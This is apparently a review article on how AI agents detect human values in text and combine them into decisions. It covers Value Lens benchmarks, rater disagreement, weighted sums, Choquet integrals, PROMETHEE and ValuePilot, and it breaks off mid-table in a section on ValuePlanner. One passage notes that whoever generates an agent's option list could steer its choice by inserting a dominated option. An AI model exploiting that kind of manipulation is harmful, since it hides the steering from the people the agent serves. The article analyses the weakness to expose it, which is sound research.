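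The third model rates how far the text supports or resists each of those values, and writes a short justification. The possible ratings are strong support, mild support, neutral, mild resistance and strong resistance. The model can also label a text as "reframing" a value, when it changes what the value means, or as having no values. In the example, the model rates achievement as mildly resisted, because the person has left that goal behind, and self-direction as strongly supported.

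A reader could dispute this result. The person has redefined success rather than turned against it, which fits "reframing" at least as well as "mild resistance". The model also omits hedonism, which happiness might suggest, and power, which titles and pay suggest. Readers can easily raise such objections because the system shows the phrase behind each label. But the justifications are also generated text and may not describe how the model arrived at its ratings.

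### Test results

De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues ran Value Lens on 7,600 sentences from the 2024 contest data, with nineteen possible values, and reported a micro F1 of 0.328. The best trained system in their comparison, by the team Hierocles of Alexandria, scored 0.390. In 2026, de la Cruz and colleagues tested the successor to Value Lens with five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

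| Model | Precision | Recall | Micro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 27.5% | 44.8% | 0.341 |
| gpt-oss | 34.0% | 33.2% | 0.336 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.8% | 48.1% | 0.328 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 34.7% | 30.2% | 0.323 |
| Qwen3 | 39.1% | 27.5% | 0.322 |

Even with the most precise model, about three labels in five did not match a human label. Value Lens and its successor scored the same with Llama 4 Scout, so the successor's extra automation did not improve detection. De la Cruz and colleagues conclude from the narrow range of scores that the system's design matters more than the choice of model. But all five models used the same design, so the test cannot show what the design contributed. The scores might be close because the human labels are hard for any model to reproduce. Running the same models without the specification would help separate these explanations, and de la Cruz and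 colleagues leave that kind of test to future work.

The comparison between 0.328 and 0.390 is also doubtful, because the two scores probably come from different sentences. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues describe their 7,600 texts as validation data, which developers use to tune a system, whereas contests normally rank systems on a separate test set. The dataset sizes also suggest that the sentences differ, because both Value Lens papers put the whole dataset at 59,662 texts, which is Yeste and Rosso's count of the training and validation sentences alone.

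The validation data also has 14,904 sentences, not 7,600. According to Yeste and Rosso, 51% of them have at least one value label, which is almost exactly 7,600. De la Cruz Fernández and colleagues may therefore have left out every sentence without a label, although neither paper says so. Leaving them out would make the task easier, because a detector loses precision whenever it finds a value in a sentence that has none. By a rough calculation, if Value Lens had also labelled the other 7,300 sentences and wrongly found an average of one value in each, its precision would have been about 17% instead of 25%, and its F1 about 0.25 instead of 0.33.

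Yeste and Rosso compare trained and prompted models more fairly, because they ran both on the same full test set. Three prompted models, with 12 to 123 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), had micro F1 scores of 0.175 to 0.264. The best trained classifier reached 0.369 with 184 million parameters. Training therefore seems to give a larger advantage than the Value Lens comparison suggests. Yeste and Rosso caution that they gave the prompted models no labelled examples, and that a few might have raised their scores.

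A single overall score also hides differences between values. Value Lens has an F1 of 0.69 for universalism–nature and 0.54 for tradition, both higher than the trained system's. But it has only 0.10 for security–personal, against the trained system's 0.42, and 0.26 for self-direction–action. These last two values are the ones in conflict at the woman's front door. Even if the test sentences differ, 0.10 is far too low for a home assistant that has to recognise when someone might fall.

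*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 newer open models in a different way. Each model read 1,000 short Russian texts and ranked the three of Schwartz's ten original values that best fitted each text. The first choice was correct 68.3% of the time, and the correct value was among the three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters, got 85.9% of its first choices right. These percentages are much higher than the ValueEval scores, but the task was easier because every text had one correct value out of ten, and the researchers kept only texts that two other language models had labelled in the same way.

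All the models in these studies are smaller or older than the strongest models now available. Their scores are therefore better evidence of what a detector that needs little compute can do than of the best possible performance.

### When readers disagree

An F1 score treats the human labels as correct. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption with 1,079 Americans, who first completed a short training and passed a screening task. Each person then read 30 posts from the social media platform X and rated how strongly each post expressed each of the nineteen values, on a scale from 0 to 6.

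One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. All its raters saw strong concern for equality in it, and none saw tradition. They disagreed about humility, because some read the post as a reminder to be humble about what one can tell from someone's appearance. Both readings are reasonable, and more training would not necessarily make the raters agree.

Across 5,211 posts, the average rank correlation between two people's ratings of the same post was 0.201, where 1 means that both put the nineteen values in the same order and 0 means no relation. This measure understates agreement. Most posts express few values, so most ratings are 0, and two people who each see a single, different value in a post get a slightly negative correlation. If both see no values, they agree perfectly, but the calculation excludes the post. The measure is therefore more useful for comparing methods than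 for judging how much people agree.

| Compared with one person's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| The trained GPT-4o, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The last method used each person's answers to 25 additional questions about posts that people tend to read differently. For each value, a statistical model combined those answers with GPT-4o's estimates to predict how that person would rate a new post. These predictions matched a person's own ratings better than another person's ratings did.

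Raters' own values also affected their labels. For eight of the nineteen values, including self-direction–action and security–personal, how strongly raters held the value helped predict whether they would find it in a post. A daughter who worries about safety may therefore see more danger than her mother in the same description of the walk, before either weighs one value against another. If the detector is trained on the daughter's labels, her priorities will affect the agent's decisions even if the agent uses her mother's weights.

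A model's high score is harder to interpret when people disagree about which value a text expresses. In the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, two people who labelled the same text chose the same value only 62.4% of the time. Individual human labels matched the reference label 78.1% of the time, while the best model's labels matched it 85.9% of the time. But two other language models had chosen the reference labels, so a third model could score well by making the same judgements as they did, without understanding values better than people do.

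The correct label depends on the question. The woman is largely the judge of whether a phone call to her daughter demotes her independence, so an agent acting for her should use her reading and not the majority's. Whether the walk endangers her depends on the ice and her balance, however anyone reads the description. The third question, which detectors trained on texts learn to answer, is which values a writer appeals to. "She walks to the shop on ice" doesn't appeal to safety, so a detector could correctly find no reference to it, but the agent would still need to account for the risk that she falls.

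### Ratings of strength

The published F1 scores for Value Lens and its successor measure only the second model, which lists the values. Neither paper compares the third model's ratings of support and resistance with human judgements, and de la Cruz and colleagues list that comparison as future work. An agent needs these ratings more than the list, because a detector that confuses support with resistance would lead the agent to choose the option it should avoid. The 2024 contest data could have provided a partial check, since its annotators also recorded whether each sentence attains or constrains a value.

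The scale might not suit an agent even if people agreed with the ratings. The third model bases them on features such as emotional tone, emphasis and repetition, so the scale measures how forcefully a text argues for a value. But an agent needs to know how much an action would help or harm. A calm note that the woman could break her hip on the step would probably get a weaker rating than a passionate plea about cold feet. A text can also support a value while describing its loss, as when a reporter who strongly supports security describes a flood that destroyed people's homes.

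### The description and its wording

A detector labels the description of a situation that it receives, so its labels can change when the description includes more text. When Yeste and Rosso gave a trained classifier the whole document around each sentence instead of the sentence alone, the set of labels changed for 52.8% of the sentences. Of those, 25% became exactly right and 18% stopped being right. In one document, a minister argued that maintaining living standards required immigration. The classifier labelled the sentence alone as benevolence–caring, but with the full document and some notes on societal security, it labelled it security–societal, as the human annotators had.

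The added notes can also cause errors. A search program picked the two entries closest to the input from a small collection of definitions and guidelines. The same notes that corrected the classification of the minister's sentence led the classifier to wrongly add security–societal to another sentence in the document. On average, such notes raised every model's macro F1 by 0.013 to 0.030. Full documents improved the trained classifiers' scores but lowered those of the prompted models, so giving a detector more background does not reliably improve it.

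These experiments changed the text around a sentence but did not reword the sentence itself. Researchers could measure the effect of wording directly by asking several people to describe the same option and counting how often the labels change. Until a designer has run this test on an agent, someone who wants the door to stay locked might get that result by describing the walk as letting a frail woman out in the dark, without changing the weights.

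A fixed form would reduce this risk. It could require a neutrally worded description of the weather, the person's health, who else the action affects and what could go wrong. The agent could also run the detector on several versions of a description and ask the woman when the labels differ. Neither measure helps if every description leaves out the ice.

Value detection can start from more than text. *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* (2026) mentions research on values in influencers' multimodal posts, which combine text with other media. Detecting values in these posts resembles detecting them in text, because a person made the posts to communicate something. Readings from a home assistant's thermometer and door camera do not express values, so another program would first have to turn them into statements about what is happening, which a value detector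 could then label.

### Recognition and understanding

Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila (2024), in *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values*, object that a system can handle value words correctly without understanding values. They distinguish *weak alignment*, in which a system gives acceptable answers in common cases, from *strong alignment*, which requires it to understand what values are, reason about people's intentions and represent what actions cause. They argue that a system without these abilities cannot reliably recognise when a situation puts values at risk.

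To illustrate this, they gave seven prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot in 2023 and 2024. Three prompts asked about dignity directly. One of these asked whether a policeman in nineteenth-century South Africa violated an Indian man's dignity by ordering him off the pavement. All three chatbots answered all three prompts well.

The other four prompts asked for something else. In one, a wealthy family at a picnic is missing a pole for its canopy and asks two servants to take turns holding up the corner. The chatbots had to say how often the servants should alternate. ChatGPT and Copilot suggested a schedule without objecting that the family was using people as poles. Gemini's answers varied between attempts, and one mentioned dignity. In another prompt, a man wants a recipe for fish from his freezer after a week-long power cut, and only Copilot warned that the fish might be unsafe. Across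 the three chatbots and four prompts, Khamassi and colleagues count one success, two mixed results and nine failures.

The experiment is small, and some of the chatbots' failures have little to do with values. The fish prompt tests whether a chatbot connects a power cut with spoiled food, and another of the four prompts contains a statistical puzzle. People may also disagree about the canopy, since many paid jobs involve standing and holding things. Khamassi and colleagues did not give the prompts to people for comparison, so it is unclear how many would have noticed what the chatbots missed. The chatbots are also several generations old.

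A stronger reply is that a value-driven agent's detector checks for values every time, so the agent does not have to notice them by chance. This check is much like the three direct questions that the chatbots answered well. If a system checked which values the picnic plan affected before scheduling it, it would be more likely to find dignity. But this only works if dignity is on the agent's list, and Schwartz's nineteen values have no separate entry for it.

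Later results from Chetvergov and colleagues partly support both sides. They examined 62 texts on which at least half of the 20 models had made the same mistake. Most mistakes concerned who benefits, who has authority or what an action leads to, and single misleading words did not explain them. The models were therefore doing more than matching vocabulary, but they still made systematic mistakes about meaning. They labelled 29.5% of the universalism texts as benevolence, treating a demand that everyone should have access to something as kindness towards particular people. They made the reverse mistake in only 2.9% of the benevolence texts.

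The models also confused security with power more than four times as often as their general labelling patterns would predict, because they misclassified protective control as domination. Such a detector might label the locked front door as the daughter exercising power over her mother, when the daughter meant to protect her. The mother might well agree with that label, but an agent needs to recognise both the daughter's motive and the effect on her mother. Chetvergov and colleagues asked the models only for the value that a text expresses, so their study does not show whether a model can predict that effect. Every prompt also named the task, so it remains unclear whether newer models would notice the servants at the picnic if someone simply asked for a schedule.

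## How does an agent choose once it knows which values are at stake?

Once a detector has rated how far each option promotes or demotes each value, the agent has to combine those ratings with the weights the person gives those values. Several formulas can do this, and they sometimes lead to different choices from the same ratings and weights. Choosing a formula therefore means judging how people trade one value against another.

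### Weighted sums

The home assistant scored its options for the front door with a weighted sum of its ratings. Much current research still uses this method. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) represents a person's value system as weights that add up to 1 and assumes that a weighted sum captures how well a course of action fits that system.

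A weighted sum cannot express a preference for balanced options. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, give an example with three options and two criteria. One option scores 0.4 on both criteria, and the others score 1 on one criterion and 0 on the other. Suppose someone reasonably prefers the balanced option and is indifferent between the other two. Their indifference requires a weight of 0.5 on each criterion, which gives the balanced option a total of 0.4 and each of the others 0.5. No set of weights can therefore reproduce this person's preferences.

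A weighted sum also lets a gain on one value make up for any loss on another. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a high enough score for helpfulness can then offset a severe breach of safety. If independence weighs 0.6 and safety 0.4, an option with the best rating for independence (1) and the worst for safety (−1) scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The home assistant would choose it over an option that affects neither value, which scores 0.

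### The Choquet integral

The Choquet integral can reward balance because it uses a fuzzy measure, which gives groups of values their own weights. Suppose self-direction–action has a weight of 0.6 and security–personal has a weight of 0.5, and ignore all other values. They are in opposite groups on Schwartz's circle, so Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez's rule gives the pair a weight of 1.175. Dividing all three weights by 1.175 normalises them to 0.511 for self-direction–action, 0.426 for security–personal and 1 for the pair.

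The agent has to choose between two ways to make the woman's walk easier. Option X, a set of ice grips for her boots, promotes her freedom by 0.8 and her safety by 0.3. Option Y, a handrail along the path, promotes each by 0.56. If the agent uses a weighted sum, it rescales the two weights to 0.545 for freedom and 0.455 for safety, and X scores higher, with 0.573 to Y's 0.56.

To calculate the Choquet integral for X, the agent goes through these steps:

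1. It sorts the ratings from lowest to highest, which gives 0.3 for safety and 0.8 for freedom.
2. Both values reach at least 0.3, so it multiplies 0.3 by the weight of the pair: 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.
3. Only freedom rises further, from 0.3 to 0.8, so it multiplies the increase by the weight of freedom alone: 0.5 × 0.511 = 0.255.
4. It adds the two results and gets 0.555.

For Y, both values reach 0.56 and neither goes higher, so the score is 0.56 × 1 = 0.56. Y now wins narrowly.

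The order changes because the two separate weights add up to only 0.936. The remaining 0.064 applies to the pair and is multiplied by the lower of an option's two scores, which is 0.3 for X and 0.56 for Y. If the two values came from the same group, the pair would weigh less than the sum of the separate weights, and X would score 0.593 against 0.56 for Y, a bigger lead than under the weighted sum. For values from adjacent groups, the coefficient is 0, so the Choquet integral gives the same result as a weighted sum.

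Grabisch, Labreuche and Vansnick (2008), in *On the Extension of Pseudo-Boolean Functions for the Aggregation of Interacting Criteria*, call criteria complementary when a good option needs both, and substitutive when one is enough. The rule for the nineteen values therefore treats opposing values as complements and values in the same group as partial substitutes. Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2012), in *Dealing with Interaction Between Bipolar Multiple Criteria Preferences in PROMETHEE Methods*, point out that fast cars usually accelerate well, so a buyer who counts both qualities in full overrates them. Fast cars are also usually expensive, so a buyer especially appreciates one that is fast and cheap. The extra credit for that combination should depend on the buyer, but a fixed coefficient of 0.25 gives balance the same weight for everyone.

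The effect is also small. With these weights, the two formulas rank X and a balanced alternative differently only if the alternative promotes both values by between 0.555 and 0.573. Both formulas rank X higher below that range and the alternative higher above it.

### Promoted and demoted values together

Both options in that example promote both values, but many real options promote one value and demote another. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez extended a design that recorded only promotion by adding demotion, so that an agent could also disagree with an option. Their agent uses a signed Choquet integral. It calculates one integral from the promoted values and another from the demoted values, then subtracts the second from the first.

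Simply unlocking the front door promotes freedom by 0.8 and demotes safety by 0.6. The promoted side comes to 0.8 × 0.511 = 0.409 and the demoted side to 0.6 × 0.426 = 0.255, so the fit score is 0.153. The weight of the pair isn't used, because one value is promoted and the other demoted. With only two values in conflict, the signed integral always ranks options in the same order as a weighted sum. If Schwartz's theory is right that opposing values usually conflict, few options will promote both and receive the bonus for opposing values.

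When options demote both values, the bonus makes an agent that prefers balanced gains choose the more uneven loss. Suppose one option demotes freedom by 0.8 and safety by 0.3, and another demotes each by 0.56. Their scores are the earlier ones with a minus sign, −0.555 and −0.56, so the agent picks the first option. Grabisch and Labreuche also describe an asymmetric version of the integral, which weights a group of demoted values by how much the total weight falls without them. With that version, the scores are −0.587 and −0.56, so the agent chooses the balanced loss.

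Neither version can represent priorities that depend on whether the outcome is good or bad for another value. In an example from Grabisch and Labreuche, a school director marks students from −10 to 10. The director cares more about language than statistics when a student is good at mathematics, but more about statistics when the student is bad at it. For some sets of marks, the signed integral could reproduce the director's choices only if language weighed both more and less than statistics, which is impossible. An older person may similarly value privacy over company while she is safe but company over privacy once she is in danger.

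Group weights can, however, stop other values from making up for a loss of safety. A designer can make safety a *veto* by giving zero weight to every group that lacks it. An option that demotes safety then gets a negative score, because the values it promotes carry no weight. The rule with coefficients of ±0.25 cannot produce a veto unless every other value has zero weight, because each value keeps its own weight.

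### The voting agent

Researchers have mostly tested these formulas in simulations. *On the relevance of value system structure for automated value-aligned decision-making* (2024) combined Schwartz's values with a Choquet integral and applied it to the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose between the same two actions, cooperating or not. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez tested the whole sequence from text to choice in a simulated UK election between the Labour Party and the Conservative Party. They chose voting because earlier studies had found that values explain votes better than social characteristics do.

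Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez began with one left-wing and one right-wing voter. Each agent receives two texts, each summarising one party's ideology. A classifier built on BERT, a small language model, rates how far each text promotes or demotes each of the nineteen values. The agent then computes a fit score for each party using a signed Choquet integral and votes for the party with the higher score.

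| Voter | Fit with Labour | Fit with the Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing | 0.0727 | 0.0265 |
| Right-wing | 0.0636 | 0.0924 |

Both agents vote as expected, though the right-wing voter's margin between the parties is smaller, at 0.029 against 0.046 for the other agent. All four scores are positive, so both agents would approve both parties if they judged each party separately. Their votes differ only because they compare the parties.

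The next simulation used 200 agents, 100 based on each voter. A program randomly changed the importance of each value by up to 0.1 plus a tenth of its original size, so an importance of 0.5 could move by up to 0.15. About 98% of the agents voted the same way as the voter they were based on. A final simulation generated 250 agents with random priorities that followed the order of Schwartz's circle. Agents who favoured self-transcendence tended to vote Labour, and those who favoured self-enhancement tended to vote Conservative.

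These results partly reflect the assumptions used to build the profiles. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez based the left-wing profile on known links between values and centre-left votes, and assumed the opposite links for the right-wing profile. An agent with the values of a typical left-wing voter then voted for the left-wing party. The 98% figure adds little, because it shows only that the random changes were usually too small to overcome the original lead. The test used no real person's values or vote, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately the agent predicts voters.

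The simulation tests the classifier to some extent, since badly wrong ratings could have led either voter to choose the other party. But with only two texts and two opposed profiles, even random ratings would have had a fair chance of success. A stronger test would survey real voters about their values, give the agent several independently written summaries of each party, and compare its choices with how those people voted.

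The classifier also biased the election toward Labour. It detected demotion of some values in the Conservative text but none in the Labour text, so the signed integral lowered every agent's Conservative score but not its Labour score. Pina-Zapata and García-Rodríguez report that agents whose values had no strong link to either ideology were therefore predisposed to vote Labour. The two original voters' scores average 0.068 for Labour and 0.059 for the Conservatives, which gives a rough idea of the bias.

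They attribute this to the classifier's precision, but the texts may also have contributed. A summary of a party's positions mostly names the values the party supports and seldom those its policies would harm. A detector could correctly identify the values in such a text and still leave the agent without the information it needs about which values would be harmed.

### Ranking by pairwise comparison

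An agent can also choose by comparing options two at a time, as in PROMETHEE, a family of methods from research on decisions with several criteria. In the standard version, as Corrente and colleagues describe it, the method takes the difference between two options' ratings on each value. A difference up to a lower threshold counts as no preference (0), a difference at or above an upper threshold counts as full preference (1), and preference rises linearly in between. The method multiplies each preference by that value's weight and adds the results. An option's *net flow* is its average preference over the others minus their average preference over it, and the option with the highest net flow ranks first.

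The upper threshold limits how much one extreme rating can affect the ranking. It also makes a catastrophe count no more than a clear disadvantage, which is a poor property for a home assistant.

PROMETHEE has a further weakness, which an invented example can show. Independence weighs 0.6 and safety 0.4, and the thresholds are 0.1 and 0.5.

| Option | Independence | Safety | Net flow without the taxi | Net flow with the taxi |
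|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk alone with a phone | 0.8 | −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Walk with a neighbour | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| Taxi to an icy side street | 0.3 | −0.8 | – | −0.775 |

When the only options are the two walks, the walk with a neighbour ranks first. Adding a taxi puts the walk alone first, even though the taxi is worse than either walk on both values. The walk alone beats the taxi by a wide margin on independence, while the walk with a neighbour beats it only slightly, so adding the taxi raises the average for the walk alone. A weighted sum ranks the walk with a neighbour first in both cases, at 0.46 to 0.40, because an option's score does not depend on the other options.

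Decision researchers call such a change *rank reversal*. *Closing a 17-Year Gap* (2025), which presents software for detecting it, warns that it can make a ranking less reliable and consistent. A language model or another program may draw up an agent's list of options, and whoever controls that program could change the agent's choice by adding an option that nobody would pick.

### ValuePilot

*ValuePilot* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2025) combines a trained detector with a form of PROMETHEE and compares the agent's rankings with those of real people. The system uses six values: curiosity, energy (food, sleep and exercise), safety, happiness, intimacy and fairness.

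To produce training data, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4 write household scenarios that involved chosen values without naming them, propose ten actions for each scenario, and rate every action on each value from −1 to 1. In a separate session, GPT-4 inferred the values from the text alone, and the system discarded examples where the answers did not match. Four people then removed implausible or inconsistent material, leaving 11,938 scenarios and 100,255 actions.

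A fairly small network learned to predict the ratings. On scenarios it had not seen, 66.7% of its ratings were within 0.2 of the reference ratings, and its average error was 0.19. Gemini 1.5 Flash, the best of four prompted models, came that close on 51.6% of its ratings, though the network had the advantage of training on the same kind of data as the test. GPT-4 supplied the reference ratings and humans reviewed them, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4's reviewed ratings more than with the people who would use the agent.

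To choose for a particular person, ValuePilot takes that person's rating *p* of each value's importance, from 0 to 1, and stretches it towards the extremes:

*p′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5)))*

Luo and colleagues added this step because people tend to give moderate ratings even when they feel strongly. It raises an importance of 0.8 to 0.95 and lowers one of 0.4 to 0.27, so the first value, which the person rated twice as important as the second, counts about three and a half times as much.

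The system then combines the network's rating of an action, written *ρ*, with a *discrepancy score* *d*, which measures how closely the size of the action's effect matches the importance of the value:

*d = 1 − | |ρ| − p′ |*

*r = w × d + (1 − w) × ρ*

Luo and colleagues set *w* to 0.3. The system multiplies *r* by a number between 0.5 and about 0.73, depending on how relevant the value is to the scenario. It then compares the actions in pairs and ranks them by net flow.

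ValuePilot replaces the two thresholds of standard PROMETHEE with a smooth S-shaped curve. With *w* at 0.3, two actions' scores on one value can differ by at most about 1.02, and over that range the curve departs from a straight line by no more than 8%. The ranking should therefore usually match the one a weighted sum of the same scores would give, and rank reversals should be uncommon. Luo and colleagues report that PROMETHEE matched people's rankings at 73.2% and the analytic hierarchy process at 72.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Multi-attribute utility theory, which usually amounts to a weighted sum, reached 67.1%. Because the curve is nearly straight, differences in how the methods rescale their inputs may explain that gap better than pairwise comparison does.

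### The test with 40 people

Forty people, about half of them students, rated how important each of the six values was in their lives. They then read 11 household scenarios and ranked the four to six actions in each by how willing they would be to take them. In one scenario, a student has just poured the last of the orange juice on a hot day and notices a housemate watching. The possible actions include sharing it, playing rock-paper-scissors for it, and drinking it while pretending not to know it was the last.

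ValuePilot and several language models predicted each person's rankings of the actions from that person's six ratings. The language models also received definitions of the values and two participants' answers as examples. Luo and colleagues counted how often the predicted first choice was right. They also measured how similar the whole rankings were by calculating the share of actions that the predicted and actual lists had in common in the top one, the top two, the top three and so on, then averaging those shares. The last row of the table follows from the number of actions in each scenario.

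| Method | First choices matched | Similarity of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| ValuePilot | 46.1% | 73.2% |
| ValuePilot without scenario scaling | 43.6% | 70.0% |
| ValuePilot without the discrepancy score | 43.5% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 69.2% |
| ValuePilot without personal preferences | 31.8% | 61.1% |
| Random order | 20.9% | 60.5% |

The clearest result is that without personal preferences, ValuePilot's full rankings were hardly more similar to people's than a random order, though it still matched more first choices than chance would. Knowing which values an action serves is therefore of limited use to an agent unless it also knows how much the person cares about them.

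The lead over GPT-5 is less secure. It is eight points, and the reported margins of error for first choices are about four points on each side. Luo and colleagues also set *w* to 0.3 after searching for the setting that best matched human choices. They describe only one study of human choices, so the tuning probably used the same answers as the test. GPT-5 was given two worked examples but no comparable tuning, and newer models might do better.

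The procedure may also have made people easier to predict. Participants first rated their values and marked which values each action expressed, and the instructions asked them to rank the actions in line with their priorities. People do none of this when they simply reach for the juice. Even under these favourable conditions, ValuePilot failed to predict more than half of the first choices. The study also did not compare ValuePilot with a program that predicts the most popular action for everyone. Such a program could do well in scenarios where most people would share the juice, even with no information about a person's values.

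### When an action opposes a prized value

The discrepancy score gives the same result for an action that strongly opposes a value as for one that strongly supports it, because it uses the absolute value of *ρ*, which discards the minus sign. The test was unlikely to expose this flaw. Suppose a person prizes safety so highly that *p′* is 1. An action that fully supports safety and one that fully opposes it both get the highest possible discrepancy score of 1, while an action that does not affect safety gets 0.

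The other part of the formula keeps the sign and partly corrects this. With *w* at 0.3, the opposing action scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4. The outcome depends on *w*:

| *w* | Fully supports safety | Does not affect safety | Fully opposes safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

With the setting used in the experiments, harm to a fully prized value counts only 40% as much as an equal benefit, whereas people usually weigh losses more heavily than gains. An action that promotes curiosity by 0.5 and demotes safety by 1 would score 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 for someone who fully prizes both. If the scenario makes both values equally relevant, the agent would choose that action over one that affects neither.

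Higher settings of *w* give worse results. Luo and colleagues suggest a *w* of 0.75 to 1.0 for decisions that personal preference should strongly drive. In that range, an action that endangers the person scores higher than one that doesn't affect their safety, and its score rises the more they value safety.

The absolute value of *ρ* makes sense as a measure of relevance, because an agent should notice that a value is at stake whether the effect is good or bad. A storm, for example, is relevant to safety because it threatens it. But when the agent chooses an action, it also matters whether the action promotes or opposes the value. Using *ρ* itself for actions would give the opposing action a score of −1.0 at *w* = 0.3.

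The discrepancy score improved the match with people's choices (see the results table). But most of the 54 actions in the questionnaire are harmless, such as starting a puzzle, cooking dinner or taking the dog out, and few clearly oppose any of the six values. To find out whether the flaw matters in practice, researchers would need to test the system on scenarios where some actions do real harm and compare it with a version that keeps the sign.

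### How detection errors carry into choices

All these formulas treat the detector's ratings as correct. With weights of 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for safety, unlocking the door and ringing the daughter if the woman is late scored 0.28, while just unlocking the door scored 0.24. An error of slightly more than 0.1 in either option's safety rating could reverse that order. The average error of ValuePilot's network was nearly twice as large, even on scenarios much like those in its training data. Keeping the door locked scored −0.24, so only a very large error, or several errors together, would make it win. Detection errors therefore mostly affect close decisions, which are also the ones where a person might want help.

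If an error affects all options equally, it often does no harm. For example, if the detector underestimates the danger of both ways of unlocking the door by the same amount, the agent still ranks them in the same order. It could still accept a plan that it should reject, though, because both scores would be too high. Errors that affect only one option, like the missing demotions for Labour, distort the comparison.

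An agent can look more certain when it misses a value entirely. If the detector misses the ice and rates safety at 0 for every option, unlocking the door without calling scores 0.48 and the plan with the phone call scores 0.36. The agent then chooses not to call, and that option leads by 0.12, three times the lead that the better plan had before. An agent told to ask the woman only when two scores are close would not ask her here, so the mistake would go unnoticed.

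Such omissions are a realistic risk because Value Lens was especially bad at detecting personal security. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) found that a trained classifier reached an F1 of 0.74 on the easier task of detecting whether a sentence expresses any value. With errors of this size, the quality of the detector matters more than the choice between a weighted sum and a Choquet integral. The two formulas gave different answers about the ice grips and the handrail only within a range of 0.018, about a tenth of the average error of ValuePilot's network.

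An agent can allow for some of these errors much as it allows for uncertain weights. It recalculates its choice with each rating moved up and down by the detector's usual error, and if the choice changes, it asks the person. To protect against a missed value, it would also have to vary the ratings of zero, including those for values the detector did not mention.

Researchers could measure how much detection errors reduce the agent's match with people's choices by replacing the detector's ratings with people's own. Participants in the ValuePilot study already marked which values they saw in each action, but did not rate how strongly each was present. If the agent matched many more first choices using people's own ratings, the detector would be the main weakness. Otherwise, the problem would lie in the formula, the six values or the assumption that people choose by their values.

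## How do an agent's decisions change with the situation?

The home assistant can give the woman's values the same weights all year, 0.6 for independence and 0.4 for safety, and still decide differently in winter and summer because the options affect those values differently. On the icy evening, unlocking the door and ringing the daughter if the woman was late narrowly beat simply unlocking it. On a dry evening in July, the walk is much less dangerous. If the safety ratings rise to 0 for the plan with the call and −0.1 for simply unlocking, the scores become 0.36 and 0.44, so the agent unlocks the door without arranging a call.

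A decision can also change because a different value becomes pressing. If the woman's neighbour broke a hip this morning, she may care more about safety tonight than she did last night on the same ice, even though her lasting priorities have not changed. An agent can handle the first kind of change by replanning, but for the second it has to track which values matter most at the moment.

### Planning in a simulated home

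*Bridging Values and Behavior* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ValuePlanner, an agent that replans as it goes. It lives alone in a simulated home and receives no tasks, so if it is hungry and the room is a mess, it has to decide which to deal with first. Its values are those of its own persona, so it is more like a simulated resident than an assistant. An earlier design, in *Towards Humanoid* (Chen, Zhangshiyin and Song, 2024), also turned a character's values into goals, in a world where all the other characters followed a script.

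ValuePlanner adapts Schwartz's ten values to a household with one resident:

| ValuePlanner's value | What it covers | Origin in Schwartz's list |
|---|---|---|
| Physiological security | Food, rest and bodily comfort | Security |
| Environmental security | Orderly surroundings without threats | Security |
| Hedonism | Immediate comfort and pleasure | Hedonism |
| Stimulation | Novelty, challenge and exploration | Stimulation |
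| Achievement | Knowledge, skill and finished projects | Achievement |
| Stewardship | Care for plants, objects and the home | Benevolence and conformity |
| Enrichment | Making satisfying rituals of ordinary activities | New, partly from self-direction |

The list omits power, tradition and universalism because the resident has no community. It also omits freedom of action, on the grounds that any autonomous agent has it by design. These choices make sense for a solitary character, but an assistant that used this list could not represent the woman's wish to go out.

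A persona gives each value a weight. The program describes the home as a list of facts, such as that an apple is on a table, and adds the agent's energy and hunger. The agent then works as follows:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reads the facts and weights and proposes a sequence of subgoals. Each subgoal is a lasting state of the home, such as a full cup, and leaves out the actions needed to reach it.
2. A second prompt to the same model criticises the plan. It estimates how much the plan would serve each value, looks for better trade-offs and returns comments, which the first prompt uses to revise the plan. The main experiments used four rounds.
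3. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, searches for actions that achieve the next subgoal, such as walking to the sink and turning on the tap.
4. The agent carries out those actions, and the simulation updates the facts.
5. GPT-4.1 reviews the remaining subgoals, whether the last one succeeded or failed. It can add, delete, reorder or merge them. For example, an agent already at the fridge might take out the milk it will need later.

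The planning program detects subgoals that the rules of the home make impossible, such as sitting on a desk. Zhang and colleagues treat a failed search as proof that the agent cannot reach the subgoal, but they stop each search after 15 seconds, so a search may fail only because time ran out.

### What revision added

The test's ten scenarios combined five personas with two starting states, such as rested and full or exhausted and hungry. The home contained 94 objects, and the agent could take 19 kinds of action. GPT-5 rated how every step in a run affected each value. A program then multiplied those ratings by the persona's weights and added them up to get the run's value gain. GPT-5 also estimated the order of the persona's values from the agent's actions alone. The preference alignment score compares that estimate with the true order and equals 1 when they match.

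| Agent | How it plans | Value gain | Preference alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
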